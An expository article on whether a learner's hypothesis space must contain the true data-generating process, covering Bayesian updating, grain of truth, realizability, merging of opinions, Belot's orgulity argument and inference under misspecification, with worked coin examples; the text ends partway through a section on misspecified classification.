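# Must the true process be among an agent's hypotheses for learning to succeed?

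## What does it mean for the truth to be among the processes an agent can conceive of?

Learning from data means using past observations to form beliefs about what produced them or what will come next. Most models of learning in statistics, computer science and philosophy of science have the same parts. The data-generating process is whatever in the world produces the observations, and the models treat it as a probability distribution over sequences of data. An agent (a person, a scientific community, a computer program) sees the observations but never the process itself. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of processes it can represent and weigh against the data.

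Nothing in this set-up guarantees that the true process belongs to the hypothesis space. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) use Θ for the set of the agent's hypotheses and Φ for the set of processes that might be generating the data, with Θ contained in Φ. The true process is guaranteed to be among the agent's hypotheses only if the two sets are equal. In the most general case, Φ contains every probability distribution, which amounts to assuming nothing about the data.

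### A coin and three hypotheses

Take a fair coin whose flips are independent. The agent does not know that the coin is fair. It considers three possibilities for the probability of heads on every flip: 0.3, 0.5, or 0.8. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns to these possibilities before the first flip, gives each one third.

Now the coin lands heads six times in ten flips. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. For one particular sequence with six heads and four tails it is about 0.00098 under the fair coin (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times), 0.00042 under the 0.8 coin and 0.00018 under the 0.3 coin. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

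P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where P(e) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses on the list. The result is the posterior, the agent's probabilities after seeing the data: 0.62 for the fair coin, 0.27 for 0.8 and 0.11 for 0.3. To forecast the next flip the agent averages the three biases with these weights and gets a 0.56 chance of heads. If a hundred flips bring exactly fifty heads, the fair coin's share passes 0.999.

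Suppose instead that the agent had never thought of 0.5 and had split its prior evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. After the same ten flips, it would give the 0.8 hypothesis a probability of 0.71 and the 0.3 hypothesis 0.29. These still add up to one because P(e) sums only over the hypotheses on the list, so the agent can't tell from the posterior that a hypothesis is missing. The agent will never assign any probability to 0.5, however many times the coin is flipped.

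### Three goals that go by the name of learning

Whether this second agent has failed depends on what it was trying to do. One goal is identification, settling on the true process itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), revised in 2026, illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some unknown date are green and all later ones are blue. An inquirer who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then names that date as the switch, ends with the right answer in every such case. She may never be certain, since a blue emerald could always come next. Her success also depends on the cases she started from. If emeralds might switch to blue and later back to green, the same policy can leave her with a false generalization.

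A second goal is predictive convergence, where the agent's forecasts approach the probabilities given by the true process, whether or not the agent ever identifies that process. An agent can achieve either identification or predictive convergence without the other. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) gives an example with a fair coin. The agent's hypotheses are infinite sequences of heads and tails, one of which will actually occur. After each flip, the agent discards every sequence that disagrees with what it has seen and spreads its belief evenly over the rest. Its belief converges, in the technical sense, on the true sequence. Yet its forecast for the next flip is always one half, because the remaining sequences are always split evenly between those that continue with heads and those that continue with tails.

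In the other direction, an agent can include the true bias of a coin among its hypotheses, give it probability zero, and still learn to forecast well. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over every bias between 0 and 1 forecasts by Laplace's rule of succession: after n flips with k heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1) / (n + 2). With a fair coin, this tends to one half. Yet the uniform prior gives probability zero to any single bias, including 0.5, and the posterior on exactly 0.5 stays at zero after any number of flips. The forecasts still converge because the prior gives positive probability to every interval around 0.5, and the posterior concentrates in ever narrower ones.

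*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on agents whose hypotheses omit the truth, applies the same rule to two sequences that no constant bias describes. If the coin strictly alternates heads and tails, the forecast tends to one half, the best any constant bias can do. If the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and is all the other side.

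The third goal is a relative guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the best member of its hypothesis space, which may itself predict badly. Loss is commonly measured as minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what then happened. Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that follows Bayes' rule has regret of at most log(1/p) against a hypothesis with prior probability p. The agent with three hypotheses and equal priors therefore never falls more than log 3 behind the best of them, over any number of flips, even if a conjuror controls the coin. That is less than someone who always says "fifty-fifty" loses in two flips. But on the alternating coin, the best of the three hypotheses is 0.5, which loses log 2 on every flip, while an agent that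 knew the pattern would lose nothing.

Whether the truth must be among the hypotheses depends on the goal. Identification requires it, almost by definition, since an agent cannot settle on a process it cannot represent. The standard theorems on predictive convergence assume that the prior gives the true process some probability, though the Laplace case shows that hypotheses close enough to the true process can sometimes be sufficient. A relative guarantee holds whether or not the truth is included.

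### Well specified, realizable, grain of truth

Three fields each have a name for the condition that the agent with 0.5 on its list meets and the other agent does not. Writers sometimes use these names interchangeably, but their meanings differ slightly.

Statisticians call a model well specified when the truth is among the processes it can describe. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) defines this as the true distribution being a member of the model class, and otherwise calls the model misspecified. The distribution includes the noise, so a model with the right curve through the data but the wrong account of the scatter around it is misspecified. The definition doesn't determine how much prior weight the truth has. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) adds the condition that, for a Bayesian to recover the true parameter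 in the limit, the parameter must in effect lie in the support of the prior. Roughly, every neighbourhood of the parameter must have positive prior probability, even if the point itself has none.

Learning theorists call their version of this condition realizability. In *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the learner predicts labels for examples, such as whether a papaya of a given colour and softness will be tasty, and the problem is realizable if some rule in the hypothesis class makes no errors. This differs from the statisticians' condition in two ways. First, it concerns only the labels, not how the examples arise. Second, noise alone can violate it. If two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, no rule based on those features is free of error. A fair coin also violates it, because every rule for calling heads or tails is wrong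 half the time, even though a statistician who writes down "heads with probability one half" has specified the coin exactly.

When the condition holds, the textbook requires the learner to reach a small absolute error with high probability, which is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. When the condition may fail, the textbook uses agnostic learning, in which the learner succeeds if its error is at most the smallest error of any rule in the class plus a small tolerance ε. If the best rule in the class errs 40% of the time and ε is 0.01, a learner that errs 41% of the time succeeds. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) lists three things that can make agnostic learning necessary: noisy labels, contradictory labels, and a relationship that the class cannot represent. Only the last is a failure to conceive of the truth. Writers on Bayesian agents use "realizable"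 more broadly, without requiring zero error. For Demski and Garrabrant, who study agents that are part of the world they reason about, a problem is realizable when the prior gives the true environment some probability. In that sense, the fair coin is realizable for an agent with 0.5 on its list.

In game theory, Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* considers two players in a repeated game, each with beliefs about the other's strategy. Those beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other has chosen. This is a condition on the prior, whereas "well specified" in its plain form concerns only the set of hypotheses. Laplace's agent has the true bias in its hypothesis space and in the support of its prior, but gives it probability zero, so there is no grain of truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*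 defines a grain of truth for countable lists and calls a prior misspecified if the truth has probability zero, yet counts Laplace's prior as correctly specified for a biased coin. The essay doesn't address this conflict, but it is evidently relying on support in the coin example. Games add another difficulty because the process to be learned is itself a learner. Demski and Garrabrant note that assuming a grain of truth can then be inconsistent, whereas elsewhere it is at worst unrealistic.

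### What counts as being able to conceive of a process

All these conditions take the hypothesis space as fixed, but in ordinary speech, what someone can conceive of includes more than the hypotheses they have already listed. The agent with only 0.3 and 0.8 has not considered 0.5, but it could state that hypothesis in the same terms. An agent that can describe a coin only by a constant bias cannot state the hypothesis that the coin alternates. It would first need the idea that a flip can depend on the previous flip or on its place in the sequence. "Can conceive of" may therefore cover the hypotheses now on the agent's list, those it could state in its present language, or those it could reach by acquiring new concepts.

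Statisticians have a similar classification, which *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) traces to Bernardo and Smith. In *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (Zulj, Jin and Magnusson, 2024), a problem is M-closed if the analyst believes that one of the candidate models covers the true process, without knowing which. It is M-complete if the analyst can conceptualize the process but cannot include it, for instance because it is too complex. It is M-open if the analyst cannot conceptualize it. Usage varies, as Zulj, Jin and Magnusson warn. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) distinguishes M-complete from M-open by whether the analyst has formulated an acceptable "belief model" of the data, and allows that an M-open problem may have no true model. None of these versions distinguishes a process the analyst could conceive of with one new idea from a process that no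 new idea would let them conceive of.

The arithmetic is easy when an agent adds to its list a hypothesis that its language can already express. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) calls this "extending the conversation", a phrase from the statistician Dennis Lindley, and points out that a new model leaves the ratios among the old ones unchanged. In the coin example, the agent with two hypotheses favored 0.8 over 0.3 by about 2.4 to 1 after ten flips. If it now adds 0.5 with a prior of one third, the new hypothesis gets a probability of 0.62, and the other two fall to 0.27 and 0.11, still at about 2.4 to 1. But the prior of one third had to come from outside the Bayesian framework. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes, the framework specifies how to update belief in a hypothesis, but not what belief to start from when someone invents the hypothesis to fit data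 already in hand. The treatise proposes giving any new hypothesis the prior 2^(−K), where K measures its complexity, as though it had been on an ideal list from the beginning. Measuring K requires a language, so this remedy helps only with hypotheses that the agent could already have stated, not those that need concepts its language lacks.

It is also unclear what an agent must be able to do with a hypothesis to count as having it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* holds that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own. A reader's comment below the essay disputes that this always matters for learning. Suppose a function labels each network with a whole number, which is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are intractable to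 compute on large networks. But an agent that can choose its own test cases can submit a network of n points, all linked to one another. The label will be n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the agent can identify a process that it could not simulate. The reply grants the example but calls it contrived, because a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn rarely contains members that are infeasible to evaluate, and it is implausible that such a class would be broad enough to include an exact description of the universe. That seems right in practice, but the example still shows that representing a hypothesis does not logically require being able to run it.

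Two questions remain. Must the true process be among an agent's hypotheses for the agent to learn, in each of the three meanings of learning? And could any agent include every process, so that the true one is always among its hypotheses? The second question matters because an agent can know that its list of hypotheses includes the truth only if it already knows the truth or knows that the list leaves nothing out. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) argues that no scientific investigator has ever had an exhaustive list, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) says that even with very flexible models, we rarely know that some hypothesis matches the true process exactly. Demski and Garrabrant give a structural reason to expect this. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of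 it. Considering only processes that a computer could calculate does not remove the difficulty. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) takes up Hilary Putnam's argument that every prior a computer can calculate gives probability zero to some hypothesis that a computer can also calculate.

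## Why must a Bayesian give the true process some probability in advance?

Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's old probability for a hypothesis h by P(e | h) / P(e). This factor is above one if h predicted the evidence e better than the agent's hypotheses did on average, and below one if it did worse. If the old probability is zero, the new one is also zero, however much evidence the agent sees. So no run of flips could convince the agent who had left out 0.5 that the coin was fair. The same is true of any set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero.

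There is an apparent exception when something happens that the agent gave zero probability. P(e) is then zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no posterior. The agent's next beliefs therefore can't come from conditioning (updating by Bayes' rule).

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, point out that a hypothesis with prior probability one also keeps that probability after every history the agent thought possible, even when the hypothesis is false. An agent that omits the true process is in this position, because it gives probability one to the false claim that the truth is somewhere on its list. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, note that the statistician who uses this formal agent usually doesn't share its certainty that something in its hypothesis space is the exact and complete truth. In social science,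 they have never seen a model that came close.

### How a small prior grows

A very small prior is quite different from a prior of zero. Suppose an agent considers three values for a coin's probability of heads, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and gives them prior probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. The coin is fair, so the agent starts out 99% sure of a false claim, that the coin is biased.

Each head multiplies the ratio of the fair coin's probability to that of the closer alternative, a 0.6 chance of heads, by 0.5/0.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore falls by 0.182 with each head and rises by 0.223 with each tail. Since heads and tails are equally common, it rises by 0.0204 per toss on average. This average gain in log-likelihood of the true process over a hypothesis is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, and it is zero only when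 the two agree.

The fair-coin hypothesis starts 49.5 to 1 behind each of the other two, a gap of 3.90 in natural logarithms. It gains an average of 0.0204 per toss on the 0.6 hypothesis, so it draws level after about 191 tosses. A lead of 100 to 1 requires a total gain of 8.51, which takes about 417 tosses. The 0.3 hypothesis is further from the truth, with a divergence of 0.087, so the fair-coin hypothesis overtakes it after about 45 tosses.

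These figures are averages, and in about one run in seven the 0.6 hypothesis is still ahead after 417 tosses. But the average gain of the fair-coin hypothesis grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. So with probability one, the fair-coin hypothesis eventually takes the lead and keeps it. A smaller prior only delays this. If the agent had given the fair coin a tenth as much probability, the fair-coin hypothesis would have needed about 113 more tosses, on average, to catch up.

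### From a positive prior to good forecasts

The argument extends to any list of hypotheses that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even an infinite one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets it out for an agent that gives hypothesis μᵢ the prior weight w(i). The agent's own probability for any event A is then the weighted sum

ξ(A) = w(1)μ₁(A) + w(2)μ₂(A) + …

Suppose that the true process μ is on the list with weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the truth's own term:

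ξ(A) ≥ w × μ(A).

The mixture is said to dominate the true process. With w = 0.01, the agent gives every event at least one hundredth of its true probability, so it never treats as impossible any event whose true probability is above zero.

The agent's forecasts must therefore become accurate. Applying the inequality to the observed sequence and taking logarithms shows that the agent's total loss exceeds that of the true process by at most log(1/w), the regret bound from the coin example in the previous section, which is 4.6 here. If the true process generates the data, the agent's expected excess loss on each toss is a KL divergence between the true forecast and the agent's own, so it is never negative. The sum of these terms over an infinite run can stay below 4.6 only if the terms shrink towards zero. The bound also limits the number of bad forecasts, because the squared error of a coin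 forecast is at most half the KL divergence. Over an infinite run, the agent can expect to be wrong by more than 0.05 on at most about 920 tosses.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger theorem in 1962. It requires only that the agent give some probability to every event that the true process gives some probability, a condition called absolute continuity. Domination guarantees absolute continuity. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes absolute continuity in both directions as agreement about which events are possible. The theorem's conclusion, as stated in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, covers the entire future path. With probability one, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability, among all events about the rest of the sequence, goes to zero as observations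 accumulate. The agent comes to forecast correctly both the next toss and long-run events, such as whether the frequency of heads will ever settle down.

Roughly, the reason is that under absolute continuity, the ratio between the probability the true process gave to the data so far and the probability the agent gave settles at a finite, positive limit. Once the ratio has nearly settled, new observations can hardly change it, so the agent and the true process must be giving nearly the same probabilities to what comes next.

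Absolute continuity is sufficient for this kind of convergence, but whether it is also necessary depends on the sense of merging. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) extended the work of Blackwell and Dubins to several senses in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*. For merging over the whole future, absolute continuity is necessary as long as the agent gives positive probability to every finite history that could occur. Suppose the true process gives an event A positive probability and the agent gives it none. The agent's probability for A stays at zero after any amount of data. But if A happens, its true probability given the data climbs towards one, so the difference between the two probabilities approaches its maximum.

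Learning to forecast only the next observation does not require absolute continuity. Suppose Laplace's agent, which has a uniform prior over biases, observes a fair coin. The frequency of heads will tend to exactly one half with probability one, but the agent always gives this event probability zero because it requires a bias of exactly 0.5. The agent's opinions about the infinite future therefore never merge with the truth, though its forecasts for the next toss do. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies weaker notions of merging like this one, which cover only the near future.

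### When there are too many hypotheses to give each some probability

Laplace's agent has done nothing foolish, because no prior can give positive probability to every possible bias. There are uncountably many biases between 0 and 1, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many hypotheses, since at most ten can each have a probability above a tenth, at most a hundred can each have a probability above a hundredth, and so on.

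Statisticians use a weaker standard called consistency. As *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) explains, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around it with probability one. David Freedman showed in 1963 that, for independent repetitions of a process with finitely many outcomes, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is in its support, meaning that every neighbourhood of the hypothesis has positive probability. In this setting, a prior can therefore be consistent at the true hypothesis even if it gives that hypothesis itself probability zero.

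A much more general theorem, which Joseph Doob published in 1953, seems to guarantee success with no such condition. It applies to any hypothesis whose truth or falsity the infinite sequence of observations would settle. In the form that Gong and colleagues give, the agent's probability for such a hypothesis will go to one if it is true and to zero if it is false, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. The proof uses the fact that an agent who updates by Bayes' rule always expects its future probability for a hypothesis to equal its present one. Bounded quantities with this property must converge, and here the limit must be the truth value because the whole sequence determines it.

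Doob's theorem allows learning to fail on a set of hypotheses with probability zero, but that probability comes from the agent's own prior. Belot gives the example of someone who is certain from the outset that a coin has a one-third chance of heads. This person's prior is consistent only at that bias, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the person gave all the other biases a combined probability of zero. The exception is harmless for a countable list of hypotheses, because a set with probability zero cannot contain a hypothesis with positive probability, but on a continuum the set can contain nearly every hypothesis. So even with Doob's theorem, the agent must still give the truth, or its neighbourhood, some probability in advance.

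### Why being in the support can be too little

If a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, an agent can fail to learn the true hypothesis even when it is in the support of the agent's prior. Freedman proved that for any two hypotheses about such a process, there is a prior that has the first in its support but leads the agent to become certain of the second whenever the first is true.

One can build a prior of this kind by hand. Suppose the outcomes are whole numbers and the true process gives every number some probability. Now take copies of the true process that are each cut off at some point. The first allows no number above 10, the second none above 100, the third none above 1,000, and so on. The copies get closer and closer to the truth, so a prior that gives each of them some probability has the truth in its support. But the first outcome above 10 rules out the first copy,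 and every other copy is eventually ruled out in the same way. Now add a false hypothesis that allows all numbers and is a finite KL divergence from the truth. If the prior probabilities of successive copies shrink fast enough, the copies not yet ruled out never have enough probability left to outweigh the false hypothesis, and the agent becomes certain of the false hypothesis.

Freedman also found that such failures are typical in a topological sense, which depends on which priors or hypotheses lie close to one another, not on how probable they are. In Belot's summary, when there are infinitely many outcomes, the typical prior has every hypothesis in its support yet fails to converge when a typical hypothesis is true. Some priors do succeed whichever hypothesis is true, but an agent has to choose them with care.

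The truncated copies fail because, although each gives nearly the right probability to every individual number, it gives zero to some numbers that will eventually come up, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition for learning from independent observations that uses KL divergence to measure closeness to the truth. For every ε above zero, the hypotheses within KL divergence ε of the truth must have positive total prior probability. The log-likelihood of such a hypothesis falls behind that of the truth by at most ε per observation on average. When ε is small enough, these hypotheses therefore eventually outweigh any rival that the data can rule out at a steady rate. The condition guarantees that the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that give nearly the right probabilities to events. Stricter kinds of convergence also require statistical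 tests that can distinguish the truth from everything outside its neighbourhood.

Laplace's uniform prior meets this condition. Every bias between 0.45 and 0.55 is within about 0.005 of the fair coin in KL divergence, and the prior gives these biases a total probability of 0.1. A prior with a grain of truth also meets the condition, because the true process has zero divergence from itself.

Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that standard priors can fail too, not only priors designed to fail. Their example is an ordinary measurement problem, in which each reading equals an unknown quantity plus an error, and the errors are symmetric around zero. The agent doesn't know the error distribution, so it uses a Dirichlet process, a standard prior whose support includes a very wide range of probability distributions. For some true error distributions, the posterior for the unknown quantity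 keeps swinging between two wrong values as the readings accumulate. The Dirichlet process gives probability one to distributions that put all their weight on a countable set of points. Every one of these has infinite KL divergence from a smooth error distribution, so Schwartz's condition fails even though the truth is in the support.

Belot reports the statisticians' rule of thumb that support is enough for learning to succeed when every hypothesis can be described with a finite number of parameters, but not when the hypotheses need infinitely many. An agent can reduce the risk of omitting the true process by considering a larger space of hypotheses, but a larger space also makes it harder to spread probability so that the agent can learn that process.

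### Hypotheses that no data can separate

Even a large prior on the truth does not ensure that an agent will identify it if another hypothesis predicts the same data. Belot imagines an agent who hears only the results of a coin's tosses and has to work out whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If the six combinations start with equal probability and the coin is a nickel that favours heads, the agent will become sure that it favours heads. But each of the three denominations will keep a probability of one third, because their likelihoods are always equal and Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratios of their probabilities unchanged.

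If some hypotheses make the same predictions, the agent's forecasts are unaffected, because the domination argument doesn't require the hypotheses to differ. Giving the true process some prior probability, known as a grain of truth, therefore guarantees that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, but identifying the process also requires data that distinguish it from its rivals.

### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

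Doob's theorem implies that a Bayesian agent gives probability zero to the sequences on which it would fail to reach the truth, so it must be certain that it will succeed. Belot calls this arrogance "orgulity" and considers it a defect in Bayesianism as a theory of rationality.

His central example is an agent who sees an infinite string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the string is periodic. Any finite string is compatible with either answer. Suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that no finite amount of data could permanently fix its view on whether "periodic" is at least as likely as not. Then someone who controls the digits can fool it forever. They repeat a pattern until the agent thinks the string is probably periodic, break the pattern until the agent thinks it probably isn't, start another pattern, and so on. If the agent is not open-minded, then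 after some finite string it keeps the same answer whatever follows, and some continuations make that answer wrong. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many strings.

Belot shows that an open-minded agent's failures are also typical in a topological sense. This sense can be defined by a game in which two players take turns extending a string by as many digits as they like. A set of strings is negligible, or meagre, if the second player can always keep the finished string out of it. The second player can use each turn to make the agent change its mind twice, so the set of strings on which the agent does not vacillate forever is meagre. Yet the agent gives probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails.

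Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods also fail on this problem, but he objects that someone who uses one of them can admit that it might fail, while a Bayesian cannot. He also doesn't think the Bayesian can dismiss the troublesome strings as sceptical fantasies, because if one of them is the true string, observation eventually rules out every false string. The agent can repair particular failures by moving some probability to the strings concerned, but only to countably many, and the new prior fails on infinitely many others. The failures that Doob's theorem allows are always on strings to which the agent gave zero probability, and because there are uncountably many strings, some will always have zero probability.

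One weakness in the argument is its link between topology and belief. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart note that the strings in which the frequency of ones tends to one half also form a meagre set. Anyone who thinks that fair coins produced the string gives that set probability one, and is surely allowed to. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, criticizes Belot on similar grounds, as if he had forbidden such opinions. Nielsen and Stewart reply that Belot needs only the weaker premise that a rational agent may sometimes give positive probability to a topologically typical set of failures. On that reading the fair coin is not a counterexample, though they still want an explanation of when typicality should affect confidence.

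Adam Elga's reply, *Bayesian humility* (2016), is that Bayesians can allow this humility if they give up countable additivity. This is the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had already objected to it with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. If each ticket has the same positive probability, the sum is infinite, and if each has zero, the sum is zero, so the rule forbids anyone to think the lottery fair. Without the rule, every ticket can have probability zero while some ticket is certain to win. Doob's theorem also depends on countable additivity, and Elga constructs a probability without it for which failure to converge has positive probability. (Agents who hold a range of probabilities in place of a single number can escape the theorem as well, as *Rethinking Convergence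 to the Truth* (2022) notes.)

Nielsen and Stewart extend the reply from one hypothesis to all of them. They prove that uncountably many finitely additive priors give positive probability to every topologically typical set of failures. One construction mixes an ordinary prior with a second prior that gives probability 1 to every typical set. Another takes any familiar prior, keeps all its probabilities for finite strings, and changes only its probabilities for claims about the whole infinite sequence.

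Gong and colleagues object that these agents are not modest in any useful way. Suppose an agent with the mixed prior gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the frequency of ones swings forever, repeatedly coming as close as you like to both zero and one. This hypothesis is true of typical strings. All of that probability comes from the peculiar part of the prior, which for each length puts its whole weight on a single finite string. As soon as the data depart from that string, only the ordinary part of the prior remains, and it gives the hypothesis zero probability. The agent is now certain that the frequency will not swing forever, and will stay certain even if it does. Gong and colleagues call this deception, because certainty of a falsehood feels to the agent like certainty of a truth. The agent initially gave deception a 10% chance, but that does not affect any decision it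 makes once it is certain.

The agent that keeps the familiar probabilities for finite strings does no better. It is certain from the start that the frequency will swing forever, and no data can change that. Gong and colleagues also combine the two methods, but the resulting agent never changes its initial probability for the hypothesis, whatever data it sees.

Elga meets Belot's challenge in its narrow form, as do Nielsen and Stewart, by showing that coherent agents can doubt their own eventual success. But in the cases that Gong and colleagues work out, the doubt either is gone when the agent needs it or does not respond to evidence. A scientist who suspects that the true process is missing from her hypotheses wants that suspicion to grow when her forecasts go badly, and giving up countable additivity does not by itself make this happen.

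## What does an agent come to believe when the true process is left out?

An agent whose hypotheses leave out the true process divides its belief among false ones. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk showed that, for independent observations and under some technical conditions, this belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true process.

With two hypotheses, the proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the true process, and let a and b be the agent's hypotheses, both false. Each observation x multiplies the odds on a against b by a(x)/b(x), so after n observations

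log odds = log prior odds + the sum of log [a(x)/b(x)] over the n observations.

By the law of large numbers, the sum grows roughly in proportion to n, at a rate equal to the average of log [a(x)/b(x)] when p generates the data. That average equals the average of log [p(x)/b(x)] minus the average of log [p(x)/a(x)], because the terms in p cancel. Both of these are KL divergences, so

log odds ≈ log prior odds + n × [D(p‖b) − D(p‖a)],

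where D(p‖a) is the KL divergence of a from the truth. If a is closer to the truth than b, the bracket is positive and the odds on a grow exponentially, whatever head start b had. Nothing in the derivation requires a to be true.

### Two ways to be wrong about a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair and the agent splits its prior evenly between a 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of heads. The divergences of these hypotheses from the fair coin are 0.087 and 0.020, as in the previous section. The log odds on 0.6 therefore grow by about 0.0668 per toss on average, or 6.68 over 100 tosses, which makes the typical odds about 790 to 1. In about one run in seven, however, 44 or fewer of the 100 tosses are heads, and the 0.3 hypothesis is more probable. After 1,000 tosses, the 0.3 hypothesis is more probable in fewer than one run in 2,000, and the typical odds on 0.6 are about 10^29 to 1. The agent is then practically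 certain of something false and keeps forecasting heads with a probability of 0.6.

The agent comes to believe the hypothesis closest to the true process in KL divergence, which may not be the closest by other measures. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down each day, and the agent's only two hypotheses are that the chance is 0% and that it is 30%. Although 0% is much closer to 1%, it makes a breakdown impossible, so its KL divergence is infinite and the first breakdown rules it out. The agent is then certain that the chance is 30%.

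If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the agent's only hypotheses for the fair coin are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. A head is four times as probable under 0.8 as under 0.2, and a tail is four times as probable under 0.2. If the agent starts with even odds, the odds on 0.8 after any number of tosses are 4 to the power of heads minus tails. This exponent is a random walk, which with probability one returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps changing its mind. Between returns, however, the exponent strays further and further from zero. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that heads and tails differ by at least four, which gives odds of at least 256 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 98%. The agent is therefore almost certain of one hypothesis or the other nearly all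 the time, although both are equally far from the truth.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this pair of hypotheses and mention a conjecture by Yang that the same effect makes Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees overconfident. They also consider what happens when one hypothesis is better than the other but still false. If the true bias is 0.6, the tosses eventually favour 0.8 over 0.2 because it is closer, but this happens slowly. After 50 tosses, 0.2 still fits at least as well as 0.8 in about one run in ten. If the true bias were 0.8, that would happen in fewer than one run in ten thousand. So when the best hypothesis is false, a worse one is more likely to fit better by chance for a long time, and this risk grows with the number of rivals.

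### Theorems for larger hypothesis spaces

Berk's conditions on the hypotheses were restrictive. In 2006, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved similar results for hypothesis spaces too large to describe with finitely many parameters, though still for independent observations. Cosma Shalizi dropped independence in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. His results use each hypothesis's divergence rate, which is the rate at which its KL divergence from the truth grows as the sequence gets longer. Under his conditions, the posterior density at each hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its divergence rate and the lowest rate among the hypotheses. This is the same formula as in the two-hypothesis case. Shalizi first found it through an analogy with natural selection, with hypotheses as competing organisms and likelihood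 as fitness.

His example is a process that emits ones in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of zeros of any length. The agent's hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order k, in which the probability of the next digit depends only on the last k digits. All of them are false, because whether a block of ones can end now depends on how many ones it already contains, and it may have begun more than k digits ago. But a larger k gives a better approximation, so no hypothesis is the best one. With a suitable prior, the agent gives up on each value of k in turn and moves to larger ones.

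These theorems require more than their counterparts for well-specified problems. Some of Shalizi's conditions concern the prior and the true process together, and he doubts that his methods could guarantee convergence with conditions on the prior alone. An agent that has left out the true process can hardly check such conditions in practice, because they depend on how well its prior suits that process.

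### A Bayesian that never finds the best classifier

With infinitely many hypotheses, there may always be a bad one that has been predicting well by chance. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove that this can mislead a Bayesian agent however much data it sees. Their agent predicts a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features, and its hypotheses are classifiers, rules for turning features into labels.

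In their construction, one good classifier errs on, say, 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones err on 35%. The bad classifiers get every easy example right, but on the hard examples, which are 70% of the total, each does no better than an independent coin toss. The good classifier is equally likely to err on easy and hard examples.

Bayes' rule needs probabilities, which a classifier doesn't supply. The agent therefore assumes, as is standard, that each classifier's error probability is the same for every example. This makes its hypotheses false, because some examples are easier than others and the features reveal which.

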